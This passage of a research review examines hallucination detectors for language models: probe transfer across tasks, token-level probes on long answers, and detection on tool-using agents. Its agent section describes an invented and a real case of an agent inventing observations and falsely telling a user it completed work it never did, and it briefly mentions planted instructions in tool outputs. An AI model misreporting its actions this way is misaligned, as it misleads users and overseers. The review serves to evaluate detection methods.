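|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | not reported |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A logistic regression probe trained on RAGTruth scores 0.80 there but 0.52 on SQuAD, a drop of 0.28. About 0.17 of that is transfer loss, because a probe trained on SQuAD itself scores 0.69. The other 0.11 probably doesn't mean that SQuAD is harder, because pooling RAGTruth's three tasks inflates the 0.80. The best scores within single RAGTruth tasks were 0.64 to 0.69, no higher than the score on SQuAD.

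ReDeEP's AUROC on SQuAD is 0.52, close to chance, whichever dataset its settings come from. It doesn't work on SQuAD with this model, so the low score is not a transfer loss. It did show a transfer loss on Dolly with answers from Llama-3-8B, where its AUROC fell from 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly to 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

Dubanowska and colleagues' choice of layer further complicates the comparison. For the transfer tests, they used the layer that did best on the combined RAGTruth data. At that layer, a logistic probe trained on RAGTruth's question-answering task scored only 0.57 on the same task, compared with 0.69 at the best layer for that task. The same probe scored 0.51 on SQuAD. About 0.12 of the 0.18 difference between 0.69 and 0.51 therefore comes from the choice of layer.

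Tests between the three RAGTruth tasks show the same weakness. At the chosen layer, logistic regression has an average AUROC of 0.58 on the task it was trained on and 0.52 on the other two. SAPLMA drops only from 0.56 to 0.55, but only because it was already close to chance on its own task. Each task has just 150 test answers, so chance alone could produce AUROCs from about 0.40 to 0.60.

Some of these AUROCs also seem to come from yes-or-no verdicts instead of risk scores. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the sparse autoencoder detector flagged 41 of 52 wrong answers (0.788) and 36 of 98 correct ones (0.367). The AUROC calculated from those verdicts is (1 + 0.788 − 0.367) / 2 = 0.711, the same value the paper reports. The AUROCs for logistic regression and random forest seem to have been calculated the same way.

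A detector can still rank answers well after its threshold stops working. When the sparse autoencoder detector moved between RAGTruth tasks, it flagged all 150 answers in five of the six tests and 149 in the sixth. Any detector that flags everything gets 0.5 from this formula, however well it ranks answers. Such a detector is useless with its old threshold, but a new one might restore its accuracy, as it partly did for SAPLMA on sentences that the model had written. The AUROCs for SAPLMA and ReDeEP on SQuAD, 0.55 and 0.52, do seem to be based on scores, so a new threshold would help them little there.

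The two datasets also define errors differently. People labelled the RAGTruth answers by checking them against the source, while a Llama-3-70B judge labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. Some of the transfer loss could therefore come from the change in what counts as an error.

### Fitting a detector to each task

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues largely remove transfer loss by fitting each trained detector separately on every dataset. They use 60% of the answers for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity is based on the average token probability, and the SelfCheckGPT version shown checks for contradictions.

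| Task | SAPLMA | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| RAGTruth | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Summarization | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Science theorems | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Tool calls | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
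| Multilingual reading | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Even when refitted to each task, SAPLMA scores from 0.67 on summarization to 0.93 on tool calls. Summarization seems hard for every method, since the best of the 16 detectors reached only 0.68 on this model. Other differences depend on the detector. On mathematics, SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT score above 0.8 while semantic entropy is close to chance, perhaps because two correct solutions can take such different steps that neither implies the other.

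Moving away from question answering therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. However, the tool-call task requires a single structured call to a suitable tool, which is much simpler than a long agent trajectory. Results also vary within question answering. SAPLMA scored 0.92 on TriviaQA but 0.72 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several documents, so an average of 0.81 would be a poor forecast for either.

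Some of the variation may come from the labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers to every task by comparing them with references, and it may judge a short trivia answer more reliably than a summary or a program. Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, so no AUROC in their results is below 0.5. This raises the AUROC of weak detectors, particularly on small datasets. On HumanEval, a code dataset with 33 test answers, random scores would give an average AUROC of about 0.59.

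### Why RAGTruth scores disagree

OpenHalDet reports scores between 0.70 and 0.78 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth across four models, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.46 in PARALLAX. Both studies fitted SAPLMA on RAGTruth, so the difference does not come from moving the detector between tasks. Results from Dubanowska and colleagues help explain the difference.

| Study | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | How the tasks were scored | SAPLMA's AUROC |
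|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model under study | GPT-4o-mini | One overall score | 0.70–0.78 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | The model under study | People | All three together | 0.75 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | The model under study | People | Each task separately | 0.55–0.60 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Probably other models | Experts | One overall score | 0.46 |

In OpenHalDet, each model writes its own answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead seem to have collected activations by running RAGTruth's original answers through Llama-3.3-70B. Other models wrote those answers (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama-2 models and a Mistral model), and a model's activations may contain less information about another model's mistakes than about its own.

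Combining tasks is another likely cause. With human labels, SAPLMA reached 0.75 on the three tasks together but no more than 0.60 on any one of them. OpenHalDet's single score could also benefit from the differences in error rates between tasks. PARALLAX describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it may have left out data-to-text, the task with by far the most errors. If so, its detectors could gain less from those differences.

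Chance could also explain part of the gap, since PARALLAX's test set was probably small. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.55 could easily score 0.46, but one with a true AUROC of 0.75 could not. The studies also used different versions of SAPLMA. OpenHalDet applies a small neural network to the average of all the answer's tokens, while PARALLAX applies logistic regression to the last token.

The labels may matter less, because Dubanowska and colleagues used human labels and got a score as high as OpenHalDet's. SAPLMA most likely detects hallucinations within a single RAGTruth task only slightly better than chance, at least for the older Llama-2-7B. Separate OpenHalDet scores for each task would show whether this holds for newer models.

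### Do rankings hold on another model?

A developer who can't refit a detector might hope to choose the best one from a published ranking. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested whether such a ranking holds on two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions. The lexical baseline measures how many words an answer shares with other sampled answers, and token margin uses the model's token probabilities.

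| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Token margin | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy ranks last of the four detectors on Llama and first on Qwen, and the rank correlation between the models is −0.80. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts", but the AUROCs are very imprecise because Llama got only 12 questions right and Qwen only 5. Each correct Qwen answer appears in a fifth of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers used to calculate AUROC. The 95% intervals for semantic entropy are 0.50 to 0.86 on Llama and 0.80 to 0.96 on Qwen. The four detectors' AUROCs on Qwen are also within 0.04 of one another. With only four detectors, two random rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

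OpenHalDet suggests a more stable ranking of detectors on TriviaQA, where its test set for Llama-3.2-3B has 1,964 answers. SelfCheckGPT ranks first on all four main models, followed by perplexity, lexical similarity and semantic entropy. The audit used different, compressed models, and perplexity is only roughly comparable to token margin, but the audit's inversion is still probably noise. The audit's more practical finding is that the simple lexical baseline performed about as well as the methods that compare meanings.

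Mittal and Mittal also tested the detectors on TruthfulQA, whose questions often prompt answers based on common misconceptions, and got AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.59. They blame the low scores on the automatic labeller, which compares the words of each answer with lists of right and wrong answers. It marked about 60% of the answers correct, although models of this size usually get less than 30% right on TruthfulQA.

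The labeller looks unreliable, but that may be only part of the explanation. Suppose 60 of the 200 answers were right and the labeller marked them all correct, along with 60 wrong ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would still score 0.65. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy, which misses learned misconceptions, scored 0.54, and perplexity scored 0.56. SAPLMA scored 0.75 on the same answers, so the task is hard for some detectors but manageable for others.

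### Training on several datasets

If a probe learns cues specific to one task, training it on many tasks might teach it a more general signal. Azizian and colleagues tested this by training probes on six of their seven datasets and testing them on the one left out. Whichever dataset they left out, these probes did substantially worse than probes trained on it. They also tried combining six separate probes, each trained on one of the other datasets. Even the best weighted combination did worse than a probe trained on the target dataset, although they chose the weights using labels from that dataset. More complex classifiers did no better than adding the separate probes' weights together.

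A single probe performed almost as well as the specialized ones when its training mixture included the target dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that a probe trained on all of its domains did well on every dataset, including those on which narrower probes had done poorly. A developer can therefore use one probe for several known tasks with little loss of accuracy, but these results do not show that the probe will work on a task missing from the mixture.

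Preiß trained probes on one benchmark and then another, sometimes freezing the weights that determine how much each layer counts. Both techniques reduced the loss of accuracy on other benchmarks, but only in some cases.

Collecting labels from the new task is a more dependable remedy, and a few hundred may be enough. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best accuracy on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers, about a fifth of the available training data. But on RAGTruth, the best single method still gave unstable results with all 400 training answers.

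## Do detectors trained on short answers work on long texts?

A trivia answer contains one claim, but a scientist's biography might contain forty, with a wrong birth year in an otherwise correct paragraph. Marking the whole biography as wrong doesn't show a reader which sentence to distrust. Some errors also have no obvious location because only the relation between two correct names is wrong. For example, a text can falsely state that a real senator blocked a real treaty.

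Long answers are expensive to label, so developers would like to train a probe on trivia and use it on long answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this, and their results are the best evidence both for and against it.

### A score for every token

Obeso and colleagues collected long answers using LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed facts, and LongFact++, a set about ten times larger that they built themselves. LongFact++ covers specialized topics, famous people, research with citations and landmark court cases. They labelled entities, such as names, dates and citations, because it is clear which tokens an entity covers. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the labels, and the audit found errors in them. Half of the labelled spans were five tokens or shorter, but Claude sometimes marked a whole clause when the error was in a relation between entities.

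Their linear probe is a logistic regression that gives each token a risk score, using the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers. A wrong entity can include correct tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Training therefore starts by pushing up the score of every token in a wrong entity, then gradually shifts to requiring just one high score. The scores of all tokens in a correct entity have to stay low throughout. At test time, an entity's score is the highest score of any token in it.

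A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the language model's weights. It detects more errors but can change what the model writes. A penalty on such changes kept them very small for Llama-3.1-8B and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on long answers and some trivia, then tested them on new LongFact prompts, TriviaQA, medical prompts from HealthBench and problems from the MATH dataset. The training data included nothing from HealthBench or MATH. Mathematical solutions have no entities to score, so they scored each one by its highest-scoring token. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, with sensitivity measured at a false positive rate of 10%.

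| Test set | Best untrained method, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Linear probe, sensitivity | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 72% |
| Medical prompts | 0.65 | 0.87 | 65% | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 69% | 0.88 | 65% |

The medical and mathematical results are evidence that probes can sometimes generalize. The medical prompts were a fairly easy test, because the answers were long, Claude labelled them in the same way, and LongFact++ already included medical topics. Mathematics was a bigger change, but differences in length may have helped the probes there. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, they have more chances of a high score. With a 0.1% chance of a high score at each token, a 300-token solution would have at least one high score 26% of the time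 and a 600-token solution 45% of the time, whether or not the reasoning was right.

### Short to long, and long to short

In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues trained each linear probe on either trivia or long answers. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia, but trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 behind when tested on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data rather than to the probe's capacity, and conclude that training needs to include long text.

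The practical advice is sound, but the asymmetry is probably smaller than it looks, because the same drop in AUROC reflects a larger loss of separation near the top of the scale. The linear probe trained on both kinds of text had an AUROC of about 0.92 on trivia and 0.85 on LongFact. If the scores of right and wrong entities follow two bell curves of equal width, a fall from 0.92 to 0.87 means the curves move closer by 0.39 standard deviations, and a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 means they move closer by 0.51. By this measure, the loss from short to long is about a third larger than the largest possible loss from long to short, whereas in AUROC it is twice as large.

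The trivia data were also unusually clear-cut. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. A question that the model answers correctly 99% of the time passes this filter 95% of the time (0.99⁵), while one that it answers correctly half the time passes only 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). The filter therefore removes most of the borderline cases, which introduces spectrum bias. This makes the trivia test easier for a probe trained on long text, and it leaves a probe trained on trivia without the hard examples it would need to work well on other data.

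The trivia test is easier even for untrained methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.94 on trivia and 0.74 on LongFact. Because this method involves no training, the drop can't be a transfer loss and must come from differences in the cases, the labels or the scoring.

Two more differences could explain part of the 0.10 gap. A judge model labelled the trivia by comparing answers with a known answer, so only the probes trained on long text could learn Claude's labelling habits, such as a tendency to flag obscure details. Obeso and colleagues also matched the number of training examples, which gave the probes trained on long text more labelled entities, because a long answer supplies many and a trivia answer only one.

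The data seem to cause the asymmetry, but length may not be the feature that matters. Researchers could test this by training on unfiltered trivia labelled by Claude, with as many labelled entities as in the long answers. If the gap closed, developers could continue training on cheap short questions as long as they kept the borderline ones.

### Transfer between models

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe built on one model could check text from another. They fed the second model's answer into the first model and applied the probe to the first model's hidden states. Across five models from four families, the AUROC of LoRA probes was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B worked about as well when its training answers came from Llama-3.1-8B.

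Probes on larger models did better on everyone's text, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. Both patterns make sense if the probe draws on what the reading model knows about the subject, somewhat as a judge model would, and not just on a trace of the writer's own uncertainty. Shared habits could contribute too, since Claude labelled the long answers from all five models. Either way, the result weakens one explanation for SAPLMA's low RAGTruth score in PARALLAX, that activations contain little information about other models' mistakes. (RAGTruth concerns errors about a supplied source, so the explanation could still hold there.)

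### False alarms in a whole response

A false positive rate of 10% per entity can produce a false alarm in nearly every long answer. Suppose a response contains 40 entities, all correct, and the detector flags each one independently with probability 0.1. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so about 98.5% of such responses get at least one false alarm.

To hold that figure to 10%, the false positive rate per entity, f, has to satisfy

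1 − (1 − f)⁴⁰ = 0.10

which gives f = 1 − 0.9^(1/40), or about 0.26%. Such a strict threshold misses most errors. The 70B LoRA probe's AUROC of 0.905 corresponds to two bell curves 1.85 standard deviations apart. This simple model predicts a sensitivity of 72% at a 10% false positive rate, the same as the measured value. At 0.26%, it predicts 17%.

False alarms in the same answer are probably not independent. A probe that gives higher hallucination scores to claims about obscure subjects might flag many correct details in a biography of a minor poet and none in one of Einstein. Suppose the false positive rate is 42% in a fifth of responses and 2% in the rest, for an average of 10%. Nearly every response in the first group gets at least one false alarm, compared with 55% in the second. The overall share is then 64%, instead of the 98.5% expected if false alarms were independent and the rate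 were 10% in every response. The average number of false alarms per response is four in both cases, but dependence concentrates them in fewer responses.

If the detector always flagged either all 40 entities or none, only 10% of correct responses would get an alarm, and no stricter threshold would be needed. A rate of 0.25% per entity is low enough under any form of dependence, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed 40 × 0.25%, or 10%. The independent case is therefore close to the worst case. The rate per entity doesn't show how many fully correct responses get an alarm, but a developer can count them.

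In an experiment on short factual questions, acting on any single alarm prevented most wrong answers but also lost more than half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B and made it decline to answer whenever one token's risk exceeded 0.5. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95 (an 83% drop) and correct answers from about 212 to 96 (a 55% drop).

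### Why scores for different units don't compare

The calculation above turned scores for entities into a verdict on a response by asking whether any entity was flagged. Belikova and Rykov treat such conversions as part of what a benchmark measures. They write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

S(d; B) = E[μ_B(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)]

The detector reads an input x, an output y and any available evidence E. The conversion Π puts the detector's result into the benchmark's unit, for example by taking the highest entity score in a response. The metric μ_B compares the converted result with the label ℓ, and E[…] averages over the benchmark's cases. The same detector can therefore get a different score when the unit, labelling rule, metric or mix of cases changes.

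Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences. Each kind of annotation is scored with its corresponding metric, and all four count as "span-level" evaluation. To see how this can happen, suppose a text gives someone's birth year as 2002, annotators mark "2002" as wrong, and a detector flags only "02". Scored by character, the detector has 100% precision and 50% sensitivity, for an F1 of 0.67. A metric that requires exact boundaries gives 0, and a sentence-level metric gives 1.

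Human annotators disagree about boundaries too. Belikova and Rykov examined a dataset in which several people had marked the same outputs. In 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one person's spans lay inside the other's. They then treated narrower annotations as predictions and scored them against a broader region that combined the other annotators' spans. The average score was 0.03 for exact matching, 0.61 for character F1 and 1.00 for their own metric, which gives full credit for any prediction inside the marked region. That metric is too lenient to use alone, because flagging one character in each region also scores 1.00.

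Claim-level scores depend on how the text is divided into claims. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904" gives the wrong year. The sentence is 100% wrong if it counts as one claim, but 33% wrong if it is divided into three claims (she won a Nobel Prize, it was for physics, the year was 1904).

Entity scores can be combined into a score for the whole response, but a response score can't show which entity is wrong. Combining the scores can also lower the AUROC a lot. If the entity scores are independent and follow the same bell curves as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.905 for entities has an AUROC of only about 0.65 for telling a response with one error among 40 entities from a fully correct one. With four errors, the AUROC is about 0.85. A benchmark that labels whole responses could therefore make a good entity detector look mediocre.

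### Later tests on longer outputs

Three later studies tested probes on longer outputs, but none repeated the comparison between training on trivia and training on long answers. The evidence for the gap of 0.10 therefore still comes from one experiment with one model.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) trained and tested detectors on LongFact using one label per response. Their own detector computes 256 features for every token, takes each feature's highest value across the response, and combines these values into a score. The table gives the range of AUROCs across three models for answers limited to 256 or 1,024 tokens.

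| Detector | TriviaQA | LongFact, 256 tokens | LongFact, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.88–0.93 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.67–0.75 |
| SAPLMA | 0.87–0.91 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Highest value of each feature | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.79–0.86 |

All three detectors do worse on long answers even though they were trained on them, so a transfer loss can't be the cause. Reading the whole response closes part of the gap, as one would expect if the evidence of an error sits near the error. Scores are higher at 1,024 tokens, but Fujikawa and Sato point out that the prompts and the share of hallucinated responses also changed, so the higher scores don't show that longer answers are easier.

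Their labels are also doubtful. GPT-5 mini judged the long answers from memory, without searching, and found lasting fault with only 35 of Llama-3.3-70B's 1,000 training answers at the longer limit. If each answer made 40 independent claims, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.09%, which is hard to believe. The judge probably missed many errors, and the AUROCs measure only how well detectors predict its objections.

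*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reused the annotations from Obeso and colleagues to train probes on Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUROC and accuracy columns are identical for every probe, and the values appear to be accuracies. On HealthBench, the precision and sensitivity of both probes imply that about 2.9% of tokens were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 97% accurate, slightly better than either probe.

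Their sensitivities at a 10% false positive rate are more informative. The linear probe, trained on long text, caught 69% of hallucinated tokens on LongFact and 74% on HealthBench but only 17% on TriviaQA, where a small neural network caught 69%. The 17% is hard to reconcile with only a small drop in performance from long texts to short answers, although the test used Qwen to process trivia answers generated by Llama and scored single tokens instead of entities.

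The most direct challenge comes from *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well a score ranks outputs by quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table shows averages over three datasets of short answers and three of longer outputs, all from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe | Short answers | Longer outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, trained on the same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
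| SAPLMA, trained on nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA, trained on a different type of task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Probe of Obeso and colleagues | 0.38 | −0.02 |

On longer outputs, the probe that had done well on LongFact was no better than chance, but these outputs averaged only about 38 words. Two of the three datasets were also news summaries, where an error is a statement that the article doesn't support, whereas Obeso and colleagues had trained their probe to find statements that are factually false. The result shows that the probe doesn't work on a different target condition, but it is weak evidence of how the probe performs on long factual answers.

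The measure of quality was also weak on longer outputs. Stacey and colleagues mainly used AlignScore, which automatically scores consistency with a reference text. On PubMedQA, the third dataset, it gave low scores to answers that said only yes or no, so it partly measured whether the model had elaborated. SAPLMA trained on a judge model's labels for PubMedQA scored 0.69 against the judge's labels and −0.08 against AlignScore. In a small check on summaries, one person's preferences agreed somewhat better with the judge than with AlignScore.

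The trivia results are harder to dismiss. In the original tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe did about as well as methods based on token probabilities. In the tests by Stacey and colleagues, the probe scored 0.37 on TriviaQA, while the probability of the whole answer scored 0.69. They appear to have used the base version of Llama instead of the chat version, which may have hurt the probe. They also kept questions the model gets right only some of the time. If those questions account for the difference, the original trivia scores overstate performance in ordinary use.

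## Do detectors work on agents that use tools over many steps?

Detectors can score well on single tool calls when trained on similar calls. Results on whole agent runs vary much more, and a method that ranks one model's failed runs correctly may rank another model's backward. These results are hard to compare with those for question answering because agents make errors that a short answer can't contain, and because most studies of whole runs test whether a detector predicts a failed task rather than a false statement.

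### Errors that short answers can't contain

In an invented example, a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to June 12 if the change costs less than $120, and to email the new itinerary to a colleague.

| Step | What the agent does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for flights on July 12 | Wrong argument |
| 2 | Receives a price difference of $140 and notes it as $104 | Misread tool output |
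| 3 | Gets an empty reply from the seat map and writes that seat 14A is free | Invented observation |
| 4 | Books the July 12 flight | Early error carried forward |
| 5 | Tells the customer that it has emailed the colleague, without having called the email tool | False report of completed work |

Calling the wrong tool, such as a hotel search, would be a variant of the error in step 1. A reviewer can find the wrong date by reading the customer's request and the misread price by looking at the tool's output, but can find the false report only by going through the whole list of calls. The booking in step 4 looks correct to anyone who sees just that step and the search results before it. (Tool outputs can also contain instructions planted by an attacker, which is a different problem from the agent's own mistakes.)

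*Beyond Final Answers* describes a real run in which an agent invented an observation. A user asked whether the water flow in an industrial chiller had shown anomalies during one week in 2020. The anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the agent reported anomalies. Someone who hadn't seen the tool's empty reply would find nothing odd in the agent's answer.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often some of these errors occur in agents that search the web and write reports. In the five agents whose plans they could assess, 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. The agents much more often ignored part of the request, leaving 4% to 28% of its requirements unaddressed. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because 75 of the 100 test queries were those that had caused the most hallucinations in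 two other agents, and the other 25 had no answer.

A run can fail even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the agent searches for July 12, which is the wrong date, but reads the price correctly, sends the email and truthfully tells the customer that it has booked a July flight. Zhan and colleagues give a similar example of a job search that ignores a request for full-time work. A run can also succeed despite a false statement, for example if the agent writes that the customer wants to fly in July, then notices the mistake and searches again. A detector of false statements should flag only the successful run, and a detector of task failure should flag only the failed one. Researchers therefore have to state which kind of detector they are testing.

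### Single tool calls

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a separate probe for each of three models. Each probe is a small neural network that reads the final layer's hidden states at the function name, arguments and closing bracket of a tool call. The data came from a public collection of conversations in which a user wants a calculation, such as a loan payment or a body mass index. They removed the recorded tool call, had the model write its own, and labelled the new call wrong if its function name or arguments didn't match the recorded one.

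| Model | Calls labelled wrong | Sensitivity | PPV | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, 86% of the probe's flags were right, but it missed almost half of the wrong calls. Its false positive rate was about 2.8%. If only 5% of calls were wrong and the probe's miss rate and false positive rate stayed the same, half of its flags would be false alarms. On Qwen-7B, a detector that flagged nothing would have been more accurate than the probe.

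Healy and colleagues compared their probes with two sampling methods, which have the model make each tool call three times and check whether the calls agree. On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's recall on wrong calls was 0.53, compared with 0.79 for both sampling methods, which also raised no false alarms. The paper concludes that the probe has higher recall, but the 0.86 it cites is the average of recall on right and wrong calls, weighted by the number of each, which always equals accuracy. The probe's advantage is that it needs no extra calls. For the other two models, the sampling results imply that about 24% and 11% of calls were wrong, compared with 43% and 17% in the probe's test, so the methods don't seem to have been tested on the same cases.

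The probe's own figures may also be too high. Healy and colleagues say they set aside 20% of the calls for testing, but their results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama cover all 2,411 calls, which would include those used for training.

The 2026 ICML workshop paper *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* found almost the reverse ranking. Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, token probabilities and agreement among five samples had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62. A probe on the model's attention patterns reached 0.957 on a 3-billion-parameter model, and a probe on hidden states reached 0.947. The best detector scored 0.888 at 8 billion parameters and 0.917 at 14 billion. In OpenHalDet's tool-call results, SAPLMA also scored well above semantic entropy.

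The wrong calls in the two studies probably differed, since sampling can't be both nearly perfect and nearly useless on the same kind of error. In Healy's study the models made the wrong calls themselves, so the errors are more realistic than ones written for a test. The workshop paper's abstract doesn't specify where its wrong calls came from. If the paper paired a right and a wrong call for each request, sampling would score exactly 0.5, as it does with paired answers. A probe can still do well on such pairs by detecting that one call looks unnatural. However, a crudely altered call would normally have a low token probability, and the workshop paper describes the probabilities of its hallucinated calls as normal. Natural errors could also produce these results if the models made the same wrong call every time.

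Even with natural errors, the high scores could come partly from easy cases. Most of Healy and colleagues' tasks need one call to a calculator, with the inputs stated in the request. They count it as a hallucination if an agent does the arithmetic itself instead of calling the tool, but an ordinary program can detect the missing call without a probe. The data also pool five agents with different tools. If some tools have higher error rates, a probe can score higher by recognizing the tool, much as ReDeEP's score rose when RAGTruth's tasks were pooled. Within the shopping agent alone, probes for Qwen-7B had an AUROC of about 0.72 with each of the ten methods the researchers used to summarize the hidden states.

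The labels could push scores in the other direction. Two different tool calls can do the same job, but a label based on matching the recorded call will mark one of them as wrong. If a probe correctly gives that call a low risk, the study counts it as a missed error.

### Scoring whole runs

Several studies of whole runs use τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, shop or phone company while following the company's rules. For the airline and shop, the benchmark checks whether the final database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced, and some tasks have other checks too. The label therefore records whether the agent succeeded at the task, not whether it said anything false.

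To get one score for a run, researchers have to combine the scores of its turns, and how they do this can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose one run has nine turns with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.3, and another has ten turns at 0.8. The first run has the higher average (0.84 against 0.80) but the lower minimum (0.3 against 0.8). Taking the minimum makes sense if one bad step ruins a run, but it can penalize an agent for a single unusual but correct step.

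Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested many such scores on five models, using τ²-bench and the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models for three of the scores. Average token probability is calculated for each action and then averaged over turns. Self-assessment is the probability the model gives to "True" when it reads the finished run and is asked whether the run succeeded. Tool agreement compares the set of tools used in the run with those used in three repeat runs.

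| Score | BFCL | Airline | Phone company | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.52–0.70 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.47–0.69 |
| Self-assessment | 0.75–0.85 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Tool agreement | 0.68–0.77 | 0.22–0.82 | 0.38–0.85 | 0.64–0.74 |

The 95% intervals are wide, typically extending 0.10 to either side of the estimate, or 0.17 for models with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures on a benchmark. On the airline benchmark, which has only 50 tasks, the best score for gpt-4o-mini was 0.65, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.81. Most differences between methods for a given model and benchmark could be chance. The broader pattern is more reliable. Self-assessment worked fairly well for every model on BFCL, while no method worked for every model on the airline tasks.

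Two other papers found weak results for older methods. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence on runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and got AUROCs from 0.468 to 0.685. The paper gives no intervals, but its success rates match one run on each of 114 tasks, so the noise can be estimated. When about half of the runs fail, chance can produce AUROCs from about 0.39 to 0.61. All three scores for GPT-4.1 on the shop tasks fall within that range, but its stated confidence on the phone company's tasks (0.685) does not. Kimi-K2.5 failed only 4 of the phone company's tasks, so chance could produce anything from about 0.2 to 0.8 there. Its scores of 0.58 to 0.66 on those tasks are therefore almost no evidence either way.

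*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B, the probability of the generated text had an AUROC of 0.205 on the airline tasks and 0.301 on the shop tasks, compared with 0.441 and 0.472 for random scores. If each task was run once, 0.205 would be too low to be chance unless successes or failures were very rare. But the same method and model scored 0.547 on τ²-bench in the paper's main results. A different mix of tasks or way of combining token probabilities might explain the difference, but such a large change makes the preliminary figures hard to rely on.

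### Why failed runs can look more confident

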